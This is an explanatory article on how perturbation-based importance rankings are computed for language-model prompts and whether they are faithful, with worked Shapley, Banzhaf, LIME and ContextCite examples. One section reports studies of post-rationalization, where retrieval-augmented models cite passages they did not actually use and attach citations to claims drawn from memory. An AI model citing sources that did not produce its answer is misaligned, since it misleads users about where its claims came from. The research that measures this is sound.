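# Importance rankings from perturbed inputs: how they are built for language models, and whether they are faithful

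## What a perturbation score measures and what a faithful ranking would be

A perturbation-based importance ranking orders the parts of a prompt by how much a language model's output changes when someone alters them. A language model continues text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and gives every possible continuation a probability. It computes these probabilities using billions of internal parameters, and nobody can tell from reading the parameters why the model gave a particular reply. An investigator can instead change the prompt, run the model again and compare the outputs. This is possible even when the model's owner keeps the internals private. People use the resulting rankings to check which passage an answer came from, or to find text that an attacker has planted in a document.

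### From a disturbed prompt to a score

Suppose a prompt contains three sentences of notes and then a question:

- A: "The budget meeting is on Tuesday."
- B: "Tuesday's calendar has one entry, the budget meeting."
- C: "The budget meeting starts at three."

Suppose a model is asked "When is the budget meeting?" and replies "Tuesday at three." To learn which sentences in the input mattered, an investigator deletes one, asks the question again, and measures how much less probable the original reply becomes. After a number of reruns, the investigator combines the results into one attribution score per sentence and ranks the sentences by score.

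An input unit is a part of the prompt that receives a score. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, mostly use sentences as units, but words, paragraphs and whole documents work the same way. The question usually stays fixed because removing it disrupts the reply whatever the evidence around it. A method that treats the question as another unit can therefore give it nearly all the credit, as *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out.

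An ablation vector records what one rerun keeps and what it drops. With the units in the order A, B, C, the vector (1, 0, 1) keeps A and C and removes B. The value function v then attaches a number to each such choice: v(S) is the number recorded when only the units in the set S remain intact. A common choice is

v(S) = log p(R | S, Q),

where R is the original reply and Q the question. The model does not write a new reply here. It only assigns a probability to the old one, given the reduced notes.

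Other studies have the model generate new text. In *Word Importance Explains How Prompts Affect Language Model Outputs*, Hackmann, Mahmoudian and colleagues (2024) replaced one word at a time with an underscore in system prompts such as "Answer concisely and always suggest using Python". They had GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) and Llama2-13B (2023) generate three new completions for each version and scored every completion for a property such as word count. A word's importance was the average absolute change in score from the original prompt. Because the absolute value discards direction, a word that lengthens replies receives the same importance as one that shortens them by the same amount.

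The underscore is one example of a perturbation operator, the rule for disturbing a unit. Five are common with text:

- Deletion takes the unit out and closes the gap.
- Masking puts a neutral marker where the unit stood.
- Replacement substitutes different text, such as another day for "Tuesday".
- Infilling fills the gap with text chosen to fit the words around it.
- Embedding noise keeps the words and adds random numbers to the vectors that represent them inside the model.

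These categories overlap. ReAgent, described in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), replaces each token with plausible alternatives, so it falls between replacement and infilling.

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that 26 existing explanation methods, most of them built for images or tables of data, differ only in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they record, and how they summarise the results. Any option for one of these choices can be combined with any option for the others. They also linked explanation by removal to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for a cause by comparing two cases that are alike in every circumstance but one.

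Mill's method is hard to apply to prompts because a sentence can be removed in many ways, and each gives a different comparison case. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in one large family of methods, because it defines what it means for a feature to be absent. One version replaces absent features with reference values regardless of what remains. Another averages over the values that would be likely given what remains. The two agree only when the features are statistically independent, and sentences in a prompt seldom are. For example, an infilling program given sentence B is likely to write "Tuesday" back into the gap left by sentence A. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a ranking is meaningful only together with them.

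### Where the method came from

In language processing, the idea goes back at least to Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They erased either a whole word or a single dimension of a word's vector, which they set to zero, and computed the relative change in the log-likelihood that a small neural network gave the correct label. Some scores were negative, meaning that the network did better without the word. In the film review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", which human raters had marked as negative, "revelatory" scored −0.90 because it pushed the network towards the wrong label. Measuring importance for the correct label is useful for finding errors, but explaining what a model wrote requires the probability of the model's own reply, whether or not it is correct.

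Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME switches off many random subsets of words, one subset at a time, and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the versions closer to the original. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a sum of one contribution per feature. They also showed that only one way of setting the contributions, the Shapley value from game theory, satisfies three properties they considered desirable. Their version is called SHAP. ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, applies LIME's procedure to the sentences of a prompt.

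### A fact that appears twice

The simplest score needs none of this machinery. Leave-one-out removes each unit alone and takes the fall in value as that unit's score:

LOO(i) = v(all units) − v(all units except i).

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives this formula, with the log-probability of the reply as the value, for AttriBoT, a program that approximates leave-one-out on long contexts. Computing the formula for n units takes n reruns plus the original run.

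The three notes about the budget meeting show what the formula can miss. The values below are invented. Each is the log-odds of the reply given a set of notes, minus its log-odds with no notes, so the empty set has value 0. The log-odds of a reply with probability p is log(p / (1 − p)).

| Sentences kept | Value v |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 6 |
| B | 6 |
| A and B | 6 |
| C | 1 |
| A and C | 10 |
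| B and C | 10 |
| A, B and C | 10 |

Leave-one-out gives:

- A: v(ABC) − v(BC) = 10 − 10 = 0
- B: v(ABC) − v(AC) = 10 − 10 = 0
- C: v(ABC) − v(AB) = 10 − 6 = 4

C ranks first, and A and B both score zero. But removing A and B together lowers the value from 10 to 1, a drop of 9, which is more than twice the drop from removing C. Shortening the prompt by deleting the two sentences that scored zero would therefore remove the day of the meeting, and with it most of the support for the reply.

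The zeros are calculated correctly. Each one means that the reply stays the same when that one sentence is removed and everything else is kept, because the other sentence still supplies the day. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), a study of long documents that repeat facts in text and charts, points out that deleting a single copy shows only whether the answer needs that copy, and that testing whether it needs the fact at all requires deleting every copy. Leave-one-out uses only four of the eight rows in the table, and they don't include the row with C alone, which shows that the reply depends on the day.

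The table also shows that C's contribution depends on what else the notes contain. C adds 1 when it stands alone and 4 when the notes also give the day. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, observe that removing features one at a time assumes the features are independent and ignores the correlations among them. That assumption fails here, both because A and B duplicate each other and because C adds more when the day is given.

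With a real prompt, the second copy of a fact may be in the model itself. If the model learned the fact in training, deleting every sentence that states it may barely change the reply.

### Sources that cause and sources that support

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of source for a statement in a model's reply: corroborative sources, which support the statement, and contributive sources, which helped to produce it. The same documents would corroborate a sentence whichever model wrote it, but contribution depends on the particular model. Worledge and colleagues define contribution for training data by asking how the model would have behaved had it never trained on the document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues apply the term to text in the prompt, where the test takes much less compute because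 removing a sentence requires no retraining.

A sentence can cause an answer that it does not support. If sentence C said that the meeting *ends* at three and the model still replied "Tuesday at three", no sentence would support the hour, but C would have caused it. The opposite case, in which a document supports an answer it did not cause, is harder to spot. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) ask a model for the capital of Germany and supply a document that names Berlin. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the document. The answer may have come from the document, or the model may have drawn it from training and then cited a passage that matched. The output is the same in both cases. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalization, and they count a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement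 and causally affected it.

Researchers tested for post-rationalization by taking short phrases from the answers of Command R+ (2024), a model trained to answer from documents, adding them to other documents, and asking the model again. It cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, and in 57% when it was relevant but had not been cited before. The higher figure shows that a matching phrase can attract a citation, but it does not estimate how many citations are unfaithful in ordinary use.

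Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, come closer to such an estimate. They changed a value, usually a date, everywhere it occurred in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. The model's answer then shows whether it used the passages, which contain the false value, or its memory of the true one. Across five sizes of Qwen2.5 (2024) and one Llama 3.1 model (2024), 1.2% to 15.7% of the testable claims came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, used other models and a different procedure, and found about one in seven citations unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia.

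Checking whether the cited passage supports the claim does not catch these cases. When Abbas and colleagues tried this with an automatic checker, it distinguished claims drawn from memory from claims drawn from the passages no better than chance. A perturbation score should do better because it is designed to measure causes, and leave-one-out did slightly better. It scored between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Abbas and colleagues attribute the weak result to redundancy. When the model can produce the same value from another passage or from memory, removing one passage lowers the value's probability only a little, whichever source it actually used.

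### Faithful and plausible

A good ranking should reflect what drove the reply. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this faithfulness, which they define as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, or how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other, and they warn that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to weigh a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

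Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights give no information about how the model decided. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness altogether.

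An explanation that looks unreasonable can still be informative about the model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The top-ranked words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". The classifier had learned from the message headers, and a reader who judged the explanation by how sensible it seemed would have marked it down for showing this.

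The same caution applies to the budget meeting. The fall of 9 when sentences A and B are both removed is a better reason to distrust their scores of zero than the objection most people would raise, that the day obviously came from one of them. That objection is about plausibility, while the fall is evidence from the model's behaviour.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this kind of reason precise by defining faithfulness relative to a stated family of interventions. The scores must predict the effects of those interventions within some tolerance, and the interventions must produce inputs of a kind the model was trained on. The leave-one-out scores above satisfy the first condition perfectly if the family contains only single deletions. If it also contains deletions of pairs, the scores for A and B predict a total fall of 0, but the actual fall is 9. Most perturbation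 methods also have trouble with the second condition, because a prompt with parts missing may resemble nothing in the training data.

Faithfulness in this sense is a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg urged. They argued that any explanation simplifies and so must be wrong on some inputs, which makes a strict yes-or-no standard useless in practice. *ICE* (2026) calls this behavioural faithfulness, meaning a match between scores and changes in the output. It reserves the term mechanistic faithfulness for claims about the computation inside the model, which rerunning prompts cannot settle alone.

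If faithfulness is tied to a family of interventions, the result depends partly on which intervention the investigator chooses. Suppose the investigator changes sentence A's "Tuesday" to "Thursday" instead of deleting the sentence. The notes now contradict each other, the original reply may well become less probable, and A, which scored 0 under deletion, rises in the ranking even though the model and the original prompt are the same. Abbas and colleagues found a real case with Qwen2.5-7B, where the share of claims that seemed to come from memory was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years from the true one and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. Perhaps the model is less likely to use an absurd date from the prompt and more likely to rely on memory instead. If so, the higher figure partly measures how strange the edit was. Any importance ranking may likewise reflect how someone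 disturbed the prompt as well as how the model behaves.

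## How many perturbation results are combined into one ranking

After running a model on many perturbed prompts, an investigator has a table of results and must turn it into one score per unit. The choice of rule for doing this can reverse a ranking even when the measurements stay the same. For the budget meeting notes, leave-one-out ranked sentence C first and gave A and B scores of zero. Several other rules, applied to the same eight values, ranked A and B above C.

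### Averages over random subsets

The simplest average comes from image recognition. *RISE* (2018) dims random combinations of pixels, records a classifier's confidence in each version of the image, and scores a pixel by the average confidence over the versions that left it visible. For a prompt, the same rule reads

M(i) = average of v(S) over the random subsets S that contain i.

Suppose every subset of the three notes is equally likely. The four subsets that contain A have the values 6, 6, 10 and 10, so M(A) = 8, and M(B) is the same. The four that contain C have the values 1, 10, 10 and 10, so M(C) = 7.75. A and B therefore rank slightly above C.

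The scores look large and close together because they have no natural zero. A sentence with no effect at all would score 6.125, the average of all eight values. Covert and colleagues point out that this rule ignores the subsets without the unit, and that bringing them in gives the Banzhaf value, a generalisation of an index of voting power:

ψ(i) = (average of v over subsets with i) − (average of v over subsets without i)

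= (1 / 2^(n−1)) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of units and the sum runs over every subset S of the other units. For A this is 8 − 4.25 = 3.75, and for C it is 7.75 − 4.5 = 3.25. When all subsets count equally, M(i) is the overall average plus half of ψ(i), so the two rules always produce the same order. The Banzhaf value has the advantage that zero means no average effect.

The Shapley value averages over orders instead of subsets. Imagine adding the notes to an empty prompt one at a time and crediting each with the rise it causes. In the order A, B, C, sentence A adds 6, B adds nothing because the day is already there, and C adds 4. In the order C, A, B, sentence C adds only 1, A adds 9 and B again adds nothing. Averaging over all six orders gives A and B 3.5 each and C 3. As a formula,

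φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where |S| is the number of units in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in S come before i.

The Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out are therefore weighted averages of the same contributions, and they differ only in the weights:

| Other notes in the prompt | Adding A raises v by | Adding C raises v by | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight | Leave-one-out weight |
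|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 |
| one | 0 (with B) or 9 (with C) | 4 (with A) or 4 (with B) | 1/6 each | 1/4 each | 0 |
| both | 0 | 4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 |

Leave-one-out puts all its weight on the last row, where B still supplies the day when A is removed. The Shapley and Banzhaf values also count the prompts in which A is the only source of the day. None of these rules is wrong, but they suit different purposes. The last row is the relevant one for deciding which single sentence to delete from this prompt, and it shows that C is the one to keep. It is a poor guide to the evidence behind the reply, because it makes the day look irrelevant.

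Researchers often prefer the Shapley value because of its axioms. As Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, recall, it is the only score that satisfies all four of these:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value of the full prompt minus the value of the empty one. Here 3.5 + 3.5 + 3 = 10.
- Symmetry: two units that add the same amount to every subset get equal scores, as A and B do.
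- Dummy: a unit that never changes the value scores zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a sentence's Shapley value for the reply is the sum of its Shapley values for the tokens.

The three properties Lundberg and Lee used are a variant of this list. One of them, consistency, requires that a unit's score not fall when the model changes so that the unit contributes at least as much as before in every context.

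Leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value also satisfy symmetry, dummy and linearity. According to Covert and colleagues, only efficiency sets the Shapley value apart from them. The Banzhaf values of the notes, for instance, add up to 10.75. Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete summary partly because of efficiency, though they allow that which property is better may depend on the use. The argument from efficiency is weaker for a ranking, because efficiency constrains the sum of the scores and a ranking uses only their order.

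Exact calculation requires a value for each of the 2^n subsets, which is more than a million for 20 sentences. The usual shortcut is to draw some orders at random, add the units one by one in each order, and average how much each unit raises the value. One order needs n + 1 values and yields one contribution for every unit. The estimates add up to the right total however few orders are drawn, but individual estimates can be badly wrong. If the only order drawn is A, B, C, A scores 6 and its exact duplicate, B, scores zero.

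### Fitting a linear formula

A surrogate model replaces the language model, for this one prompt, with a formula simple enough to read:

g(z) = b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + bₙzₙ.

Here zᵢ is the entry for unit i in the ablation vector z. Least squares gives the coefficients that minimise the sum of the squared differences between g(z) and the measured values. The coefficient bᵢ is the score of unit i.

If the fit has no penalty and counts every subset once, these coefficients are exactly the Banzhaf values. Across all subsets, zᵢ is uncorrelated with any other unit's zⱼ, because zⱼ is 1 in half of the subsets where zᵢ is 1 and in half of those where zᵢ is 0. Least squares therefore gives each zᵢ the coefficient it would get if it were fitted alone. That coefficient is the average value where zᵢ is 1 minus the average where it is 0, which is the definition of the Banzhaf value. If the subsets are drawn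 uniformly at random instead, the coefficients approach the Banzhaf values as the number of draws grows.

For the budget notes, the fitted formula is

g = 0.75 + 3.75a + 3.75b + 3.25c,

where a, b and c are 1 when the prompt contains the corresponding sentence. The formula predicts 8.25 for A and B together, where the measured value is 6, and 4 for C alone, where the measured value is 1. It accounts for about 71% of the variance in the eight values. The rest comes from the duplication of the day and from the way the hour counts for more once the day is known, and three separate scores cannot express either.

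*Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) uses this equivalence to estimate Banzhaf values from a small sample of subsets. It presented the equivalence as new for value functions in general, but Covert and colleagues had already proved it, and *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) credits the equal-weight result to Hammer and Holzman. On eight tabular datasets, with 20 evaluations per unit, the regression's error was typically a tenth or less of the error of estimates that simply average the sampled contributions or values. One reason is that two units may happen to appear together often in a small sample. A difference of averages then assigns part of each unit's effect to the other, while a joint fit separates the two effects.

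### LIME and the weight given to nearby prompts

LIME's linear fit, as mentioned earlier, gives more weight to versions of the text closer to the original. For each version, LIME first picks at random how many words to keep and then which ones. The version's weight is

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where D is the distance between the disturbed text z and the original x (cosine distance, in the case of text) and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ribeiro and colleagues justify the weighting by locality: a model may be too complicated for any linear formula overall and yet behave almost linearly close to one input. LIME also limits the explanation to K words. It selects them with LASSO, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fits the final weights by ordinary least squares on those K words only.

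Proximity weights can change the ranking of the budget notes. Suppose the fit halves a prompt's weight for each sentence removed, so that the full prompt has weight 1, a prompt with two sentences 1/2, a prompt with one sentence 1/4 and the empty prompt 1/8. The coefficients become 2.67 for A and B and 3.67 for C. C is first again because the prompts with the most weight still contain a copy of the day. Covert and colleagues show that the fit gives exactly the leave-one-out scores in the extreme case where only the full prompt and the single deletions have any weight.

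The rate at which an investigator removes sentences has the same effect as a proximity weight. Halving the weight for each missing sentence is equivalent to drawing prompts that keep each sentence with probability 2/3 and then weighting them equally. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) shows that least-squares fits with unequal keep probabilities produce a weighted version of the Banzhaf value. For the budget notes, with a keep probability p, the scores are

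A and B: (1 − p)(6 + 3p)

C: 4 − 3(1 − p)².

The two expressions are equal at p = 5/9, or about 56%. At p = 0.5, A and B rank first, with scores of 3.75 each against 3.25 for C. At p = 0.6, C ranks first, with 3.52 against 3.12 each for A and B. As p approaches 1, the scores approach the leave-one-out scores. As p approaches 0, they approach the effect of adding each sentence to an empty prompt, which is 6 for A and B and 1 for C. Averaging the scores over p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley values, which are 3.5 for A and B and 3 for C. A study that ranks units using randomly ablated prompts should therefore report the keep probability, since it can determine which unit ranks first.

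### KernelSHAP

LIME's weights come from a judgement about what counts as close. Lundberg and Lee asked instead which weights would make the linear fit return Shapley values, and found

π(k) = (n − 1) / [(n choose k) × k × (n − k)],

where k is the number of units in the subset and (n choose k) is the number of subsets of that size. With ten units, a subset of one or nine units has weight 0.1, and a subset of five has about 0.0014, seventy times less. The weights are thus high at both ends, for nearly empty prompts as well as nearly full ones. LIME's fall steadily with distance from the full prompt.

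At k = 0 and k = n the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. This forces the fitted formula to match the empty and full prompts exactly, which is how the method enforces efficiency. For the budget notes, the intercept must be 0 and the three coefficients must add up to 10. With n = 3 the remaining six subsets all have the same weight, 1/3, so the task is an ordinary least-squares fit to six values under those two conditions. If A and B both have coefficient s, C must have 10 − 2s, and the sum of squared errors is

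2(s − 6)² + (9 − 2s)² + (2s − 6)² + 2s².

This is smallest at s = 3.5, which gives C a coefficient of 3. These are the Shapley values already found by averaging over orders.

Software handles the infinite weights either by using the two conditions to eliminate two unknowns, as Lundberg and Lee suggest, or by substituting a large constant, such as one million (*Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, 2024). For long prompts, it fits only a sample of the subsets. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that drawing subsets with probabilities proportional to π is equivalent to drawing them uniformly and weighting the errors by π. Software should do only one of these, because doing both would apply the weights twice.

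The kernel matters most when the model is not linear. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared it with LIME's exponential kernel and found that the choice significantly changed how much credit each feature received for non-linear effects. The paper also found that regression estimated the Shapley values of non-linear decision trees much more accurately than averaging over a small sample of orders.

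Later methods estimate the same values as KernelSHAP but make better use of a limited number of runs. Many pair each sampled subset with its complement, so if one prompt contains only A, the next contains only B and C. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that this helps because the Shapley value depends only on the differences v(S) − v(complement of S). Anything that raises both members of a pair equally has no effect on the Shapley value, and pairing keeps it out of the fit. In one of their tests, with 14 units and the small language model DistilBERT (2019), 1,440 evaluations gave a mean squared error of 0.00062 for sampled orders and 0.000077 for LeverageSHAP, a refinement of KernelSHAP that uses pairing.

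The surrogate can also be nonlinear. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, fit an ensemble of decision trees to the sampled values and compute the trees' Shapley or Banzhaf values exactly. They can then estimate the same values for the trees' prediction errors and add the two sets together. Shapley and Banzhaf values are additive across functions, so this sum estimates the scores of the original model. The trees can represent that A and B are duplicates, but the output is still one number per sentence, and with enough measurements the scores come to the same 3.5, 3.5 and 3.

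### ContextCite and the assumption that few sentences matter

Kernel weights and clever sampling still leave the problem that a long document may contain more sentences than anyone wants to pay reruns for. ContextCite deals with this by assuming that most of the scores are zero. For a context of d sentences, its procedure is:

1. Draw ablation vectors uniformly from all 2^d possibilities, so that each sentence has an even chance of staying in.
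2. For each vector, delete the excluded sentences and compute the probability p that the model assigns to the original reply.
3. Convert p to log-odds.
4. Fit a linear formula to the log-odds with LASSO.
5. Use the coefficients as the attribution scores.

To explain one statement within a longer reply, step 2 uses the probability of that statement given the question, the remaining context and the preceding part of the reply. Step 3 converts this probability to log-odds because a linear formula can produce values outside the range of 0 to 1. The conversion also changes which effects count as large. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.90 is smaller than a fall from 0.55 to 0.45, but in log-odds the first is a fall of 2.4 and the second a fall of 0.4.

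LASSO minimises the average squared error plus a penalty,

average of (measured value − g(z))² + λ × Σ |bᵢ|,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. When the fit includes every subset equally, the effect is easy to calculate: each Banzhaf value moves towards zero by 2λ, and any value that would cross zero stops there. With λ = 1, the scores of the budget notes become 1.75, 1.75 and 1.25. With λ = 1.7, they are 0.35, 0.35 and 0, and the sentence that gives the hour has dropped out of the explanation. A limit of K = 2 words or sentences, in the style of LIME, would do the same under equal weights. It would select both copies of the day and discard the hour.

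The penalty is worth this risk when measurements are scarce. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024) explained a reply by Llama-3-8B with 32 ablations of a context that had 98 sentences. An ordinary fit would have 99 unknown coefficients and only 32 equations, so infinitely many formulas would match the data exactly. LASSO picks one with few non-zero coefficients. This worked well in the example because two sentences accounted for most of the reply, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. The effects don't add up this way in the budget notes, because A and B duplicate each other.

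To support the assumption that few sentences matter, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted the sentences whose removal changed the probability of a statement by a factor of at least two. In news summaries and in questions about Wikipedia articles, the count was often small even when the context was long. But they removed one sentence at a time, so their count, like leave-one-out, misses duplicated facts. More sentences may matter under uniform ablation, which removes half the context on average and so often leaves only one copy of a duplicated fact.

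ContextCite's scores are best read as approximate Banzhaf values, shrunk towards zero. They are not guaranteed to satisfy the efficiency axiom. A comparison with leave-one-out on the same context therefore reflects different definitions of importance as well as different amounts of computation.

### Updating scores round by round

ReAGent keeps a running score for every token and revises it after each disturbed prompt. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, designed it for models that generate text one token at a time, and it explains one output token per run. It starts from random importance scores and repeats the following steps:

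1. Choose 30% of the context tokens at random.
2. Replace them with words predicted by RoBERTa (2019), a smaller language model trained to fill gaps.
3. Compute Δp, the fall in the probability of the output token.
4. Raise the scores of the replaced tokens and lower the scores of all the others.

The size of the change in step 4 is log((1 + Δp) / (1 − Δp)). If the probability falls by 0.4, every replaced token gains 0.85 and every other token loses 0.85. If the probability rises, the signs switch. Softmax then turns the running scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

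To decide when to stop the loop, the program replaces the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores and checks whether the original output token is still among the model's three most likely continuations. If it is, the loop ends, so the number of rounds varies between prompts. Because the score changes accumulate, a longer run tends to spread the scores further apart. This makes a score of 0.2 in one prompt hard to compare with 0.2 in another, so the order of tokens within a prompt is more meaningful than their scores.

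Two tokens can swap ranks only through rounds that replace one of them and not the other, because in all other rounds their scores change by the same amount. Suppose a version of ReAGent replaced one sentence of the budget notes per round, and replacing a sentence was equivalent to deleting it. Replacing A or B would change nothing. Replacing C would raise C's score and lower the scores of A and B by the same amount. C would rank first, as with leave-one-out, but the order of the duplicates A and B would depend only on their random starting scores, not on the model.

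In a long prompt, ReAGent's 30% sample includes both copies of a duplicated token in about 9% of rounds, whereas uniform ablation removes both copies in 25% of prompts. ReAGent can therefore detect redundancy, but fewer of its runs provide evidence of it. The advantage of its lower replacement rate is that the perturbed text stays closer to the original.

### From scores to a ranking

The example now has these scores, all from the same eight measurements:

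| Rule | A | B | C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 4 | C |
| Average when present | 8 | 8 | 7.75 | A and B |
| Banzhaf value, or unweighted linear fit | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.25 | A and B |
| Shapley value, or KernelSHAP | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 | A and B |
| Linear fit, weight halved per missing sentence | 2.67 | 2.67 | 3.67 | C |

Sorting the scores involves choices, such as how to treat negative ones. In an invented example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has the flu. "Sneeze" and "headache" have positive weights, and "no fatigue" has a negative one because it counts against the prediction. Suppose the meeting notes had a fourth sentence, "This calendar may be out of date", which lowered the value by 5 in every prompt. Its Shapley value would be −5, and it would come last in a ranking by signed score and first in a ranking by absolute score.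 Signed scores are suited to finding text that supports a reply, and absolute scores to finding any text that influences it, including text that lowers the value.

The ranking also depends on whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging. A sentence that raises the value by 3 in half of the prompts and lowers it by 3 in the other half has an average effect of 0 but an average absolute effect of 3. Hackmann and colleagues, in the study of system prompts described earlier, averaged absolute changes, so a word with inconsistent effects could still rank high. Shapley and Banzhaf values average the signed contributions first, so a word whose effects cancel out ranks low even if the investigator then sorts by absolute score.

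Ties are common, and a sorted list hides them. A and B are interchangeable and so have the same score, but a program has to print one first, and many sorting routines keep the order in which the units appear in the prompt. LASSO produces large groups of ties. If it gives 90 of 98 sentences a score of exactly zero, the order of those 90 is arbitrary, and so is most of what a comparison of two complete rankings would measure. The order of units with slightly different estimated scores can also be unreliable, because the differences may be due to sampling error.

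Many applications use only the top k units. Cohen-Wang and colleagues pass the highest-scoring sentences back to the model as a shortened context, or flag them for inspection as possible attacks. But the k highest-scoring units are not always the best set of k. For the budget notes, the top two sentences by Shapley or Banzhaf value are A and B, which together have a value of 6, while either of them with C has a value of 10. Leave-one-out ranks C first, with A and B tied for second, so it happens to find one of the best pairs even though its zeros for A and B are misleading.

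Some methods avoid this problem by searching directly for a small set with a high value, without computing individual scores. For the budget notes, such a search would return A and C, or B and C. Covert and colleagues warn that it may mislead in another way, because it is liable to select only one of a group of correlated features. A reader who saw only A and C might conclude that B was irrelevant, or that correcting A would be enough to change the answer.

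Finally, an investigator may have scores for tokens but want to rank sentences. The obvious method is to add up the scores of each sentence's tokens, which is consistent with how a linear surrogate predicts the effect of removing several units. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses this kind of sum in a method called AT2. The method uses the model's attention weights, which are internal numbers that govern how much each token draws on earlier ones. AT2 adds up the weights on a sentence's tokens, then combines the sums from the model's many attention components using coefficients learned from ablations of other examples. After learning the coefficients, it needs no new ablations for a new prompt, but it does need access to the model's internals.

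Summing token scores to rank sentences favours long sentences. If every token has a score of 0.05 from noise alone, a sentence of 30 tokens gets 1.5 and a sentence of six gets 0.3. Averaging removes that advantage, but it gives too low a score to a sentence in which only one word, such as "Tuesday", affects the model's output.

The sum of the parts' scores can also differ from the score a larger unit gets when it is removed whole. If A and B are treated as one unit, present or absent together, leave-one-out gives that unit 9, although the separate scores sum to 0. Its Shapley value is 7.5, while the separate values sum to 7. Its Banzhaf value is 7.5, which equals the sum of the separate values, and Covert and colleagues note that this always holds when two units merge. The equality can fail for larger groups. Merging all three notes gives a single unit worth 10, while the separate Banzhaf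 values add up to 10.75. Since most sentences have more than two tokens, summed token scores only approximate sentence scores under any of these rules. When the question is about sentences, removing whole sentences measures their scores directly and usually takes fewer runs.

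## Scoring free text, long prompts and units that act together

The eight values for the budget notes were given in advance. With a real model, an investigator has to extract each value from a written reply, spend compute on every rerun, and decide how to handle sentences whose effects depend on one another.

### Turning a reply into a number

A scalarizer is a function that turns a model's text output into the single number that the value function needs. The term comes from Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, who built a framework called MExGen to explain summaries and answers. When the model's probabilities are available, MExGen uses the mean log-probability of the tokens in the original reply:

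S(x) = (1/ℓ) × Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x),

where x is the perturbed prompt, yₜ is the token at position t of the original reply, and ℓ is the number of tokens in that reply. This is the reply's log-probability, log p(R | S, Q), divided by its length. The division makes scores for short and long replies comparable. It cannot reorder the units for any one reply, because ℓ is the same in every run, with one exception: if the investigator fits the scores with LASSO and leaves the penalty unchanged, the smaller numbers push more units to zero.

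Many commercial models return only text. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, had to leave the Claude and GPT-5 families out of a comparison because neither gives users any log-probabilities. With such a model, the investigator has it write a new reply to each perturbed prompt and measures how similar that reply is to the original. MExGen offers several measures:

- Embedding similarity converts each reply into a vector and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.
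- BERTScore matches each token of one reply with the most similar token of the other and averages the similarities.
- BARTScore gives the new reply to a second language model, BART, and takes the mean log-probability that BART would produce the original reply from it.
- Entailment scoring uses a model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, and takes the log-odds that the new reply follows from the original.

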